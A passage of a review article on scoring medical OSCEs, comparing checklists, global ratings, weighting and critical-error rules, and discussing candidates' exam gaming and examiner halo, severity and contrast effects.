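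The global ratings don't show which explanation is right, because the raters were also emergency physicians, may have known the people they were rating, and gave almost everyone close to the maximum. Patient outcomes don't settle the question either. Training residents in central lines has reduced bloodstream infections, but no one knows which of the listed steps were responsible. And because the study included no students or residents, it can't show whether novices would have outscored these physicians. It does show that raters can be very confident in someone who misses six of 29 steps, which could matter to patients if one of those steps was keeping the field sterile.

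### Twenty-seven stations in internal medicine

Wood and Pugh (2019) call the idea that checklists are insensitive to expertise a "doctrine" and point out that it relies mainly on two psychiatry stations. To see whether it generalises, they analysed three sittings of a nine-station OSCE taken by internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth postgraduate years. Examiners had used both checklists and rating scales, so Wood and Pugh could compare the two at 27 stations.

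The ratings rose with training while the checklist scores did not at only one of the 27 stations, which could easily be chance. At 13 stations, both scores rose equally. At the other 13, either both rose by different amounts, only the checklist scores rose, or neither did. Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists were as sensitive as ratings at most stations. Since 13 is just under half of 27, that "most" must include some of the other stations, possibly ones where neither score rose with training.

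Even so, this is a serious problem for the general claim. If long lists of actions routinely penalised better doctors, the effect should have appeared at more than one station. The study also covered 27 clinical problems, compared with two in the original.

But the two studies cover different ranges of experience. The family physicians in the 1999 study had finished their training, whereas Wood and Pugh's most senior participants were still residents. If checklist scores rise during training and fall in later practice, both results could be correct. Fourth-year residents may know more of what belongs in a full assessment but not yet be in the habit of leaving things out.

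Sydney Smee's Ottawa dissertation, *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, makes a larger comparison, using licensing examination stations on the kind of problem where the original effect appeared. Smee tried to predict who would pass the depression and delirium stations on the checklist and on the rating scale, using a model with three variables representing expertise. The model explained 16.4% of the variation in pass/fail decisions on the rating scale at both stations, compared with 12.7% at one station and 5.7% at the other on the checklists.

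On this evidence, checklist decisions are less related to expertise than rating decisions, at least for these two psychiatric problems. The figures don't show that experts failed, and the model left more than 80% of the variation unexplained on either form. The ratings also had the weakness described earlier, a close correlation with how well the candidate interacted with the patient. Smee found the strongest evidence of validity for the depression scale, and questioned whether rating scales suit every OSCE case.

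### When the penalty appears

Checklists are most likely to penalise experts when experienced doctors conduct a diagnostic interview and an examiner counts their questions. The 1999 study tested that situation, and no other study here fully reproduces it. In surgery and ultrasound, where experts also have to do most of the listed steps, more experienced people scored higher. Emergency physicians with more years in practice scored lower on placing central lines, but fading skill could explain that as well as a bad checklist could.

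The range of experience among candidates matters at least as much as the task. A medical school that examines final-year students has little reason to worry, since none of them has years of independent practice. The GMC and MCC examinations raise more concern because their candidates qualified abroad, and some have already worked as doctors for a long time. A checklist that works against experienced interviewers would put those candidates at a disadvantage.

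Whether a checklist penalises experts also depends on what it includes. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, complain that much of the research treats a checklist as a series of done/not-done items, when newer lists concentrate on essential features or group related actions together. Experts who ask only what they need will inevitably lose marks on a list of everything a doctor might ask. They should lose far fewer on a shorter list, restricted to what a competent doctor would never leave out. The 1999 result is therefore evidence about long lists of questions and should not be applied to all checklists.

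### Is training level a fair stand-in for competence?

Researchers rarely have a direct measure of who is better at the task, so all of these comparisons assume that people with more training are better. The assumption is fairly safe for surgical residents one and six years into training. It is weaker for the family physicians, who were experienced generalists but not psychiatrists, and weaker still for emergency physicians who insert two or three central lines a year. A clerk who has just finished a psychiatry placement might take a more complete psychiatric history than a family doctor, and would then deserve the higher checklist score.

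Even when the assumption holds, a score that rises with training is weak evidence that a test is valid, because age, confidence and fluency rise with training too. A test of how many hospital staff a candidate knows by name would separate consultants from students very well, but it would be unsuitable for licensing doctors. Global ratings are especially exposed to this problem, because examiners can usually see roughly how old a candidate is and may rate accordingly. The opposite result is more informative. If scores fall as training increases, researchers should find out whether the test is faulty or the more experienced people really are worse at what it measures.

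That requires a measure of performance that depends on neither seniority nor the examiner's impression. Regehr and colleagues also obtained independent evaluations of the operative outcomes. The global ratings predicted these better than the checklists did, much as they had with training level. This is better evidence for global ratings than any comparison of juniors with seniors, though it comes from surgeons working on models. For diagnostic interviews, the nearest equivalent is whether the doctor reached the right diagnosis. Hodges and colleagues found no significant difference on that measure between the physicians and the students who had outscored them on the checklist.

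## Can better items, weights or critical-error rules repair a checklist?

Choosing better items makes checklist scores somewhat more consistent, and weighting the items changes the result for a few candidates near the pass mark. Critical-error rules, which fail a candidate for certain mistakes whatever the total score, do the most to stop dangerous candidates from passing. They also make a wrong mark by an examiner far more serious, since it alone can fail a candidate.

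### Keeping the items that separate diagnoses

Medical schools have often been vague about where their checklist items come from. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* cites a review of 29 papers, of which only 41% described how the checklist was developed and only three mentioned using published evidence.

If long lists of questions penalise experts, one repair is to drop the questions that a good doctor could reasonably skip. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) tested this on 155 fourth-year students in Chicago in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*. Faculty at four medical schools wrote six standardized-patient cases, each with a "thoroughness" checklist of about 20 items. Four clinicians then picked the items that help distinguish between the competing diagnoses, and the researchers compared students' scores on the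 full and shortened lists.

| Measure | Full list | Discriminating items only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the standardized patients' marks (kappa) | .75 | .84 |
| Item discrimination | .28 | .42 |
| Internal consistency | .80 | .92 |
| Generalizability | .504 | .533 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Item discrimination measures how well an item separates high-scoring candidates from low-scoring ones, and generalizability estimates how well the scores would hold up with other cases.

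The rise in internal consistency is striking because removing items normally lowers it. By the Spearman-Brown formula, randomly removing half the items from a checklist with a reliability of .80 would lower its reliability to about .67. The items the clinicians removed must have correlated only weakly with the ones they kept.

Generalizability matters more to an examination board, and it hardly changed. If the two coefficients describe the six-case examination, a board would need about 24 cases to reach .80 with the long lists and about 21 with the short ones. Needing about three fewer cases would help, but students' uneven performance from case to case remains the bigger problem.

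Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that students can perform thoroughness items "without thinking", so those items add variation unrelated to clinical reasoning. This is plausible, but they had no separate measure of reasoning to test it, and raters' relevance ratings for the two sets of items didn't differ significantly. They also tested only students, so the results can't show whether a shorter list would stop experienced doctors from losing marks.

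At the chest-pain station, a list of discriminating questions would raise candidate B's percentage but would not lower candidate A's, because A asked every question and would get full marks on any selection of them. To lower A's score, the examiners would have to add items for what a candidate concludes and does. A strict selection would also remove the question about allergies, which matters for safety but not for the diagnosis.

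### Twenty items or forty

Another argument for short lists is that examiners may lose track of long ones. Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, expected accuracy to fall as they added items. They filmed a student acting out four scripted stations, and a panel of four emergency physicians watched the films repeatedly to agree on the correct marks. The panel also ranked each station's 40 items by importance, and the top 20 became the short list.

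Fifty-seven emergency physicians and senior residents then scored the films, using a short list for two stations and a long list for the other two. On the 20 core items, they gave the correct mark 85.6% of the time with the short list and 84.5% with the long one. The difference wasn't significant and was well below the five percentage points the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Agreement between observers didn't differ significantly either.

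So doubling the list did little harm, at least for physicians watching a video at home, who could have paused or replayed it. A longer list may be harder for standardized patients, who have to play their part while remembering what the candidate did. Hurley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which standardized patients became less accurate as their lists grew from five items to thirty. The higher kappa for the short scores in Chicago suggests that standardized patients recorded the discriminating items more accurately than the rest. It is not evidence that shorter lists improve accuracy, because the short scores apparently came from the same completed forms as the long ones.

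More worryingly, trained doctors got about one mark in seven wrong with either list, and more than one in four on the vertigo station with the short list. When marks are simply added up, many of these errors cancel out or lose a candidate only a point or two. They are much more serious under the strict rules discussed below.

### Why weights usually change little

*Weighting checklist items and station components on a large-scale OSCE* (2014) compares four scoring models, from simple to complex, on three sittings of an OSCE for medical licensure in Canada. Reliability and pass rates were similar under all four, the scores correlated strongly, and few candidates' results changed. Choosing weights takes up experts' time, and the paper recommends spending that time on something else.

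This happens because good candidates tend to do well on most items. If the examiners double the value of one item, most of the extra points go to people who were already ahead. The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case, where n items have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Let c be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The correlation between the weighted and unweighted totals is then

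r = 1 ÷ √(1 + c²(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

Suppose a checklist has 20 items, and the examiners give ten a weight of 1 and ten a weight of 3, so that c is 0.5. If the items are unrelated (ρ = 0), the weighted and unweighted totals correlate at .89. If each pair of items correlates at a modest .2, the totals correlate at .98, and the weights barely change the ranking.

More unequal weights have more effect. To put candidate B ahead of candidate A, the correct diagnosis had to be worth more than twelve questions. With 20 questions weighted 1, the diagnosis weighted 12 and the same ρ of .2, the weighted and unweighted totals correlate at .85. Weights also matter more when an important item doesn't correlate with the others, as at this station, where the thorough candidate missed the diagnosis.

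Even when two sets of scores correlate highly across a year group, results can change for candidates close to the pass mark. Homer and colleagues checked for such changes in a 13-station final-year OSCE at Leeds by scoring the examiners' existing marks with both the school's weights and a simple scheme. Eight candidates, or 3%, got a different overall result. Five met the standard only under the simple scheme and three only under the weighted one. Candidates who did not meet the standard had to sit twelve more stations.

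Homer and colleagues also express the eight changes as about 30% of the borderline candidates, assuming that the borderline group is a tenth of the cohort, about 27 people, and includes all eight. The figure for an earlier cohort was 28%. The percentage depends on how broadly one defines the borderline group, but a weighting decision can still make a student take another examination, which gives that student good reason to ask who made the decision.

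Removing the weights also removed partial credit. An item that the school scored 0, 1 or 4 for not done, done and done well became 0, 0 or 1, so a student who did it adequately got no credit. This may explain some of the eight changes. The school recalculated the pass mark from the examiners' global grades under each scheme, so the overall pass rate hardly moved (88.9% with weights and 89.7% without).

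Weighting improved the results slightly. Reliability was .69 with weights and .68 without, and checklist scores shared 53% of their variance with the examiners' global grades instead of 51%. The second gain arose partly because the weights reflect what examiners already value. An analysis of the American licensing examination, cited by Homer and colleagues, provides stronger support for weighting. It found that scores with expert weights were more closely related to candidates' clinical knowledge and written notes than scores with equal weights were.

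Equal weighting of checklist items remains common. In the training programme described in *Procedural Curriculum to Verify Intern Competence Prior to Patient Care*, missing a safety step lowers a new doctor's score by the same amount as missing any other step.

### A grave error that costs one mark

Weighting every item equally causes the most trouble when a candidate makes one error that could seriously harm a patient and does everything else correctly. *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists* (Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues, 2011) looked for such cases in videos of 34 first-year residents inserting a central line into a model. Two trained physicians scored each video on a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale.

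On the global rating, 13 residents were not competent to perform the procedure alone. Eleven of them had scored at least 80% on the checklists, though the paper's table of cut-off points implies ten. Of the eleven, five had broken sterile technique. Four had let go of the guidewire, typically for about half a minute, which risks losing it inside the patient's vein. The other two had each tried more than six times to enter the vein.

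The 21-item checklist includes "Never let go of the guidewire". A resident who lets go of it and does everything else correctly scores 20 out of 21, or 95%. The checklist has no item for the number of attempts, so a resident who inserts the needle seven times can score 100%. Giving the guidewire item more weight could lower the first resident's score, but weights can't penalize an error that isn't on the list.

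Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem. With a pass mark of 90% on the 21-item list, six of the 13 incompetent residents would still pass, while five of the 21 competent ones would fail.

The standard here was the raters' own global judgement, and the two raters agreed only moderately on who was competent (kappa .52). Ma and colleagues accept that the checklist could arguably be the standard instead. But the errors are visible on the videos and plainly dangerous, so it is hard to dismiss the 11 failures as a matter of opinion.

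Other central-line checklists have similar gaps. Ma, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization*, reviewed 25 of them and found that seven had no safety items and four had no infection-control items. Some had a narrow purpose, such as letting nurses record infection risks, and weren't meant to cover the whole procedure. The review suggests a global rating scale for assessors who can't cover the whole procedure.

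On an error-focused checklist, the examiner records mistakes instead of completed steps. Canadian researchers built a 15-item version for lumbar puncture after consulting 13 experts in three rounds. They compared it with a conventional 21-item checklist on 18 recorded performances, again using global judgements of competence as the standard. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance of correctly identifying the incompetent performer from the checklist scores of a random pair, one competent and one incompetent. Guessing gives an AUC of .5. The error-focused checklist had an AUC of .85 and the conventional one .11.

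The second figure, an AUC of .11, is doubtful. It is much worse than guessing and would mean that incompetent performers nearly always scored higher than competent ones. The analysis may have treated high scores on both lists as signs of incompetence, which is correct for a list of errors but backwards for a conventional checklist. If so, the conventional list's true AUC would be .89, about as good as the new form's. Even without this doubt, an experiment with only 18 recordings would be weak support for error-focused lists.

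The error-focused list also had an internal consistency (alpha) of only .35, compared with .79 for the conventional one. But a list of unrelated dangerous errors can have a low alpha and still be useful, because a doctor who contaminates a needle isn't necessarily more likely to insert it in the wrong place.

Rating the whole performance can work better than looking for serious errors. *An Examination of the Impact of Simulation and Multimedia Instruction* (Lord, 2017) compared a checklist, a critical-error tool and two global rating scales for assessing junior residents in Calgary on central lines. The global scales outperformed the checklist and the critical-error tool.

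### Three candidates under five rules

A plain sum of item scores is *compensatory*, because strength on some items can make up for failure on others. Under *conjunctive* scoring, a candidate must meet every item in a group. A critical-error rule usually combines the two by requiring a sufficient total and none of the mistakes on a short list.

Suppose the examiners rewrite the chest-pain checklist with ten items. Eight are questions to ask, including one about allergies. The other two are identifying aortic dissection and ordering an urgent scan. Candidate A asks all eight questions but misses the dissection and doesn't order the scan, and scores 8 out of 10. Candidate B identifies the dissection and orders the scan but asks six of the questions, leaving out the one about allergies, and also scores 8.

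Candidate C does all ten things. The examiner, looking down at the form, misses C's question about allergies and leaves that box blank, so C's recorded score is 9.

| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensatory, one point each, pass mark 60% | 80%, pass | 80%, pass | 90%, pass |
| Compensatory, diagnosis and scan worth four points each | 50%, fail | 88%, pass | 94%, pass |
| Conjunctive, all ten items required | Fail | Fail | Fail |
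| 60% overall, with diagnosis and scan critical | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 60% overall, with allergies critical too | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Better items have given A and B the same score, but the plain sum still passes A, whose patient could die. Weights fix this if the examiners choose them well. With a pass mark of 60%, A fails once the diagnosis and the scan are worth three points each. But at six points each, a candidate who asks nothing, guesses the dissection and orders a scan would pass with 12 points out of 20. The useful weights are therefore three to five points, and adding more questions or moving the pass mark would change that range.

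A critical-error rule doesn't need this balancing, since no number of questions can make up for missing the dissection. The American medical licensing examination has used an intermediate approach for its computer-based cases, with negative points for dangerous choices. A candidate who makes a serious error loses many points but can still earn them back elsewhere.

The last row shows that the results depend heavily on which items are chosen as critical. B did forget to ask about allergies, so a panel could defend failing B, but C fails because of the examiner's mistake.

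### What strict rules cost

Some programmes require every item. Lenchus describes a central-line checklist on which trainees must perform every item completely and also score highly on subjective assessments at the bottom of the form. The results from Ma and colleagues suggest how severe such a rule can be. Requiring all 21 items would have failed all 13 incompetent residents, but also 19 of the 21 competent ones.

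Examiners' mistakes make this worse. If an examiner has a 2% chance of wrongly leaving each box blank, a candidate who performs 20 required steps perfectly has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of losing at least one mark and failing. Requiring fewer items at each station gives limited protection, because the risk builds up across the examination. Ten stations with two required items each still have 20 in total, so the chance of wrongly failing is the same 33%.

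A 2% error rate is optimistic compared with the roughly 14% that Hurley and colleagues found. However, their observers tended to give students the benefit of the doubt, so they probably withheld marks wrongly less often than they awarded them wrongly.

To protect candidates, a dental licensing board in the United States uses three examiners and counts an error only if at least two of them record it. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, analysed a year of the board's results, covering 284 candidates and 882 procedures. A minor error, such as leaving a cavity not quite ready for the filling, loses the candidate a point, while a critical error, such as drilling so deep that the tooth needs a crown, means automatic failure.

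Of the 280 critical errors that examiners recorded, a second examiner confirmed only 111, or 40%. For composite (tooth-coloured) fillings, it was 11 of 46. An unconfirmed error may still be real, since one examiner may have noticed something the others missed. But most OSCE stations have only one examiner, so any critical error recorded there would fail the candidate without a second opinion. In the earlier example, with its 2% error rate, requiring two of three independent examiners to record the same critical error would reduce the chance of wrongly failing a perfect candidate from 33% to about 2%. This would take three times as many examiners, and some real errors would not count because only one examiner saw them.

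The critical-error rule was the sole reason for 22 of the 31 failed procedures outside root canal work. In amalgam fillings, candidates who made more minor errors also tended to make more critical ones (a correlation of .55), which suggests that both reflect poor skill. In composite fillings the correlation was only .06. The critical errors there may reveal a weakness that the other items miss, or they may be occasional lapses that poorly predict how the candidate will perform next time. Failing a candidate is easier to justify if the error reveals a weakness than if it is a lapse.

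Experts also have to agree on what counts as critical, and Davis-Becker and Buckendahl warn that they may attach too much importance to very small parts of their field. The dental board treats every error in root canal work as critical, and the pass rate for that procedure was 80%, compared with 94% to 96% for the others. Another group of experts agreed on a 31-item form for bedside ultrasound and classed 16 of the items as critically important. Requiring all 16 would be close to requiring the whole form. Developers who train AI models on rubrics with all-or-nothing criteria also have to decide which criteria are critical.

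*Setting mastery learning standards* offers a narrower test, supporting conjunctive standards (each of which must be met to pass) for key areas of knowledge and skill and for items that affect clinical outcomes. By that test, letting go of a guidewire should count as a critical error, but asking the history questions out of order shouldn't. Many items are harder to classify. For example, no one knows which steps in placing a central line prevent infections.

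## What do candidates do when they know how they are scored?

Candidates adapt their consultations to the form they expect the examiner to use. The best evidence is a randomized experiment in *The effect of candidates' perceptions of the evaluation method on reliability of checklist and global rating scores* (McIlroy, Hodges and colleagues, 2002). Fifty-seven students took the same ten stations. The researchers told half the students that checklists would count and the other half that global ratings would. The examiners didn't know which form each student expected, and they completed both forms for everyone.

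The students who expected checklists scored higher than the other group on the checklists and lower on the global ratings. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of students' expectations depended on which form was used to score them. If one group had just had better students, it would have scored higher on both forms.

*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) reports that students who expected checklists asked many closed questions to gather information, while those who expected ratings asked far more open questions and put more effort into their relationship with the patient. That would explain both halves of the result, because closed questions cover a list quickly but a string of them makes a consultation feel like an interrogation.

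The two scores differed even though the same examiner filled in both forms, which normally makes the scores more alike. But an interaction shows only that the gap between the groups differed from one form to the other, not that each gap on its own was larger than chance. The researchers also changed only what students expected, not how their school had taught them, and a school that used only ratings for several years might see a bigger shift.

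The experiment suggests another explanation for why students outscored family physicians on psychiatric checklists in the 1999 study. Students take examinations often and know that asking questions earns marks. The physicians had been out of medical school for years and may have interviewed much as they did at work. Some of the students' advantage could therefore come from skill at taking OSCEs rather than from how experts reason.

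### Lower reliability among students who expected ratings

In a less cited result from the 2002 experiment, McIlroy and colleagues found that both forms were less reliable across stations in the group that expected global ratings. They calculated alpha separately for each form in each group.

This result is odd if reliability depends only on the form. Both groups had the same stations and forms, and the examiners did not know how the groups differed. So if the result is real, the students must have behaved differently. Perhaps those who expected checklists used the same routine at every station, while those who expected ratings had no routine and had to guess what each examiner would like. A student who guessed well at one station and badly at the next would get uneven scores on either form.

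Small changes in the average correlation between stations noticeably affect alpha. If all ten stations have equal variances and their average pairwise correlation is .20, alpha is (10 × .20) ÷ (1 + 9 × .20) = .71. If the average correlation drops to .12, alpha falls to .58.

The students who expected ratings could also have been more alike in ability by chance, which would lower alpha on both forms. With 28 students and ten stations, an observed alpha of .70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .50 to .84, so chance alone could easily produce quite different alphas in two groups of this size.

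Even so, the result should worry a school that plans to change forms because of reliability figures, since those figures may come from students who were preparing for a different form. In Mahmoud's own study, for example, 71 final-year students in Riyadh each completed three stations, and one physician at each station filled in both a checklist and ratings of four domains. The two scores correlated at .858, and in each of the three groups of students the alphas for the two forms were within .04 of each other. But the students knew that only the checklists would count. Mahmoud recommends combining the two forms and expects this to change how students approach the examination, in which case the Riyadh figures may no longer hold.

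### Three kinds of behaviour that people call gaming

Changing one's behaviour to score better isn't always bad. Suppose three candidates at the chest-pain station suspect a torn aorta, and all know that the checklist has an item for asking about allergies. If asked, the patient says he once reacted badly to the contrast dye used for the scan.

The first candidate would normally forget the question but remembers it because it earns a mark, then warns the radiologist after hearing the answer. The second asks the same question, says "great", and orders the scan with dye without warning the radiologist. The third never asks, but talks with such calm authority that the examiner doesn't notice the omission and gives a high rating.

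The first candidate has adapted to a legitimate standard, and the patient is safer for it. The second has performed an item without understanding it and gets the same mark as the first. The third has impressed the examiner. A school should encourage the first behaviour and discourage the other two, which need different remedies. The second candidate would lose marks if the form also covered how they used the answer, while catching the third takes a more attentive examiner. The same distinction applies when developers train an AI model against a rubric.

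Much of what looks artificial in an OSCE may be harmless adaptation. *Scenes, symbols and social roles* (Gormley, Johnston and colleagues, 2020) analysed ceiling-camera video of six third-year students in Belfast, each at three stations, during an examination that counted. Candidates came through the curtain rubbing sanitizer into their hands with their arms stretched out at chest height so that the examiner could not miss it, which looks silly but still cleaned their hands.

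A simulated patient in another Belfast study compares the OSCE to a driving test, in which learners hold the wheel at "ten to two" although hardly anyone drives that way afterwards. An examination can make people show that they can do something, but it can't make them keep doing it.

### Asking the question and ignoring the answer

Students give the fullest account of the second kind of gaming. For *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations*, Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019) filmed 12 students at a British medical school in 21 simulated consultations. The stations closely resembled the school's OSCE, with seven minutes for each consultation and a clinician filling in a checklist. Afterwards the students watched their own videos and explained what they had been thinking.

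Candidates called some questions "OSCE boxes" and asked them to earn marks rather than to reach a diagnosis. One had already worked out what was wrong but kept asking questions. Another was so busy getting through the questions that she didn't always process the replies. A third said he was sure he could get full marks at these stations because he would have written out the likely checklists beforehand.

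This is direct testimony that students can perform thoroughness items without thinking, which Yudkowsky and colleagues could only infer from scores. It also shows that candidates reason from how examinations are designed as well as from what the patient presents. One student assumed that an ECG in the room had to be abnormal, since nobody would supply a normal one. Another stopped expecting ECGs once she had met one, and a student suspected that she had missed something when a history seemed too simple. None of these inferences works in a real clinic, where most tests may be normal and two patients in a row can have the same disease.

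Students can be wrong about which questions are useless, though. One of the 12 thought that a doctor would ask about suicide in an examination but not in real life. Another always asked about smoking and never knew whether it was a waste of time. Asking about suicide can matter a great deal when a patient is distressed, as can asking about smoking when a patient has chest pain. In these cases the checklist may have been right and the student's understanding poor, in which case deleting the item would be a mistake.

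Witheridge and colleagues studied volunteers at one school in a practice session, with no comparison group that expected global ratings. Some of the rushing surely came from the seven-minute limit and from being watched. Students said they feared a pause would look like ignorance, and one kept asking questions just to seem competent. They might have felt the same pressure with a global rating.

Candidates in the Belfast videos behaved similarly when marks were at stake. One warned the patient that things would be "quite fast paced" and asked for yes or no answers. Some asked rapid questions as the closing bell rang or counted off symptoms on their fingers. A patient holding her head rated her headache at nine out of ten, and the candidate moved straight on to her general medical history.

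*Current Trends and Opportunities for Competency Assessment in Pharmacy Education* adds that candidates may change the order or timing of a task to collect more points, and that a checklist may ignore order. At the chest-pain station, a candidate who asks about allergies after the dye is injected would still get the mark on most checklists.

### Rehearsed sympathy

Empathy is especially easy to reduce to a phrase. When a simulated patient in the Belfast videos said his father had died of a heart attack at 59, the candidate looked down at a notebook, said he was sorry to hear it, and asked whether the patient smoked.

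In *Empathy in Medical Education*, Laughey, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 senior students and nine tutors at two British schools, who recognised that OSCEs encourage students to express empathy to earn marks. One student described adding a remark about how hard things must be, in order to "tick a box". A tutor advised students to find words that felt right to them instead of relying on stock phrases. This is good advice, but it is hard to mark whether a student has followed it.

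Simulated patients noticed this too. Corrigan, Reid and McKeown (2021) interviewed seven of them in Belfast for *‘Why didn’t they see my scars?’*. One told a student that her character's mother had died a couple of days earlier, and he replied "fantastic!" Another had two abdominal scars, each more than ten centimetres long, but student after student examined her abdomen and reported no scars. They had learned that reporting on scars is part of the examination, and they recited the normal finding without looking.

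In a third story, a student spent most of a station comforting a simulated patient with a probably fatal diagnosis. She was moved, but also worried, because he was "not ticking off the examiner's boxes". She thought a student who knows less but knows which boxes to tick can do fairly well. That is only an impression, because the study compares no marks and so can't show how often box-ticking earns higher marks than sincere care, or by how much. A doctor who offers comfort but never gets to the treatment has also left out something the patient needs.

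### Can candidates bluff their way to a good rating?

Global ratings give candidates no list to memorise, but candidates can work on the impression they make. One of the seven simulated patients advised students to sound confident even if they didn't know what they were talking about. Simulated patients in Belfast award a global mark of their own, so this advice came from someone who gives ratings, but it doesn't prove that sounding confident raises the marks she or anyone else gives.

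Examiners notice much besides clinical content. For the doctoral thesis *It does not need to be voiced to be counted*, Alnasser (2016) showed 18 OSCE assessors two videos each of students displaying several kinds of non-verbal behaviour, then interviewed the assessors about their marks. Body language influenced the global ratings, though assessors varied in how they responded to it. Interviews like these can show that assessors noticed a student's posture, but they can't measure how many marks good posture is worth.

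Many examiners think they can tell genuine experience from a performance put on for the exam. Hyde, Fessey and colleagues (2022), in *OSCE rater cognition*, had 31 examiners in England, Scotland and Ireland think aloud while they marked videos. The examiners regarded OSCEs as rather fake and looked for signs of genuine experience, such as a crisp percussion note or an easy manner with the patient. One complained that a student who did a station brilliantly got no more credit than those who had only ticked the boxes. An overall judgement can give that student more credit, which is an advantage if the examiner is right about who was brilliant.

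A student can practise a confident percussion technique in front of a mirror. One examiner believed they could tell whether a student would have felt the edge of an enlarged liver, even when there was none to feel, and nothing in the station could have proved the examiner wrong. All the candidates in the videos were competent, so the study didn't test whether these examiners can spot an incompetent one.

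Charm may also affect checklist scores. Another examiner admitted that they weighed rapport heavily and were less likely to notice a missed question when rapport was good. Gormley and colleagues saw examiners spend much of each station looking down at the checklist, so they heard more of the performance than they watched. Such an examiner might also miss the scars.

The 2002 experiment doesn't show whether bluffing works. Students who expected ratings got higher ratings, but they may have earned them by asking better questions and listening more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need actors to perform the same consultation, with the same clinical mistakes, once hesitantly and once confidently, and none of these studies did that. The closest evidence is the link Smee found between rating-scale scores and rapport with the patient, but good rapport isn't the same as bluffing.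 There is good evidence that candidates adapt to checklists, some of them without understanding, but only suggestive evidence that polish alone can raise a rating.

Outside formal examinations, people can influence a rating before anyone has observed the performance. For *Misbehavior or misalignment?*, Strand, Gingerich and Daniels (2025) interviewed 16 trainee doctors in Edmonton and 27 of their supervisors about short workplace assessments. Supervisors used a four-point scale to rate how independently a trainee could do a task, and could skip a detailed list of milestones if they gave the top grade. Supervisors recognized that this might tempt people to give the top grade, and one trainee wondered whether a high score reflected good work or the supervisor's wish to avoid the list.

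Trainees also chose which case to submit. Supervisors sometimes filled in a form for an unsuitable case, or let a rating reflect their general opinion of the trainee, because they thought the trainee deserved credit for the day's work. Strand and colleagues interpret these acts as workarounds by busy people whose forms didn't fit the job, not as misconduct. The programme was still a pilot, and the ratings didn't yet decide whether anyone passed.

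## How do overall judgements go wrong, and how do examiners check them against checklists?

An overall judgement goes wrong when something other than the performance affects the score, such as the examiner's severity or the standard of the previous candidate. Researchers have demonstrated several of these errors in experiments, though the evidence is stronger for some than others. Many medical schools have examiners complete a checklist and also give a global grade. The schools use both to set a pass mark, and an exam station where the two often disagree may need revising.

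### Halo and severity

To isolate a halo effect, researchers need performances that differ in one quality and match in another. Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, trained students in Heidelberg to play candidates at surgical stations. Some learned an excellent performance and others a borderline one, but all learned the same behaviour towards the patient, such as introducing themselves and keeping eye contact. Twenty examiners scored four videos from one station. They gave the excellent candidates an average of 4.80 out of 5 for social behaviour and the borderline candidates 4.13.

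Experienced and inexperienced examiners showed the effect equally. It also appeared on a form with five separately scored items, so splitting a performance into items doesn't remove it. However, the performances may not have been perfectly matched. The borderline students were told to hesitate over some answers, and a few overdid it. A hesitant doctor may well seem less reassuring, in which case those students deserved part of the lower mark.

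Examiners who scored the same videos also differed in severity. The borderline script was written to earn 17 points out of 25, the pass mark. Experienced examiners gave it an average of 15.15 and inexperienced ones 13.50, so both groups would usually have failed a candidate who was meant to just pass. The newer examiners whom Hyde and colleagues interviewed also tended to be stricter. They focused on small omissions and feared passing an incompetent student, while experienced examiners formed an overall view sooner and forgave more.

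In a real examination, examiners can differ widely in how harshly they score. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, analysed a third-year OSCE at Keele University in England, where station scores could range from 6 to 27. After adjusting for candidates and stations, they estimated an average score of 12.3 for the harshest examiner and 26.9 for the most lenient. The candidates' averages ranged only from 14.3 to 23.0. The examiners' range is probably exaggerated, because each estimate is uncertain by about four points either way and the extremes of nearly 80 estimates will include some flukes.

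A candidate who meets a dozen examiners will usually meet both harsh and lenient ones, so the greater risk is that one circuit has a harsher group of examiners than another. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* describes a way to check this. Examiners in different groups score the same videos, and statisticians adjust the candidates' marks for the severity of their group. In one large examination, the adjustment moved 26.9% of students by at least a tenth of the ranking but changed only one student's pass/fail result. In an earlier trial, it changed up to 16% of pass/fail results, depending on the pass mark.

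Examiners can also become stricter or more lenient during a session. At Keele, examiners gave the same videos an average score of 19.9 when they came early in the sequence and 18.6 when they came late. That 1.3-point difference could have changed the result for nearly a quarter of the performances in that OSCE. But the full set of live and video scores showed no significant trend, and researchers elsewhere have found scores rising through one OSCE and falling through another. A school therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to check its own data.

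### Contrast with the previous candidate

In a contrast effect, a good performance lowers the score of the next one and a poor performance raises it. Peter Yeates and colleagues have run the main experiments. In 2011, they had 41 doctors in England and Wales score videos of trainees interviewing patients. Twenty doctors first watched three good performances, and the other 21 watched three poor ones. All then scored the same three borderline performances. Those who had seen good trainees gave failing scores 55% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had seen poor ones. Yeates and colleagues summarise this early work as showing that contrast explained 24% of the variance in scores, more than the 18% due to examiners' general severity.

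A single previous candidate can produce the effect. Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015), in *Relatively speaking*, showed 61 clinicians the same videos in different orders. The borderline performance averaged 3.55 when nothing came before it and 2.96 after a good one. The tone of the clinicians' written comments shifted in the same way, which suggests that their impression of the trainee had changed, not just the score. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* attributes the effect to assessors blending the performances they have seen, especially the early ones, into a standard for judging the next, largely without realizing it.

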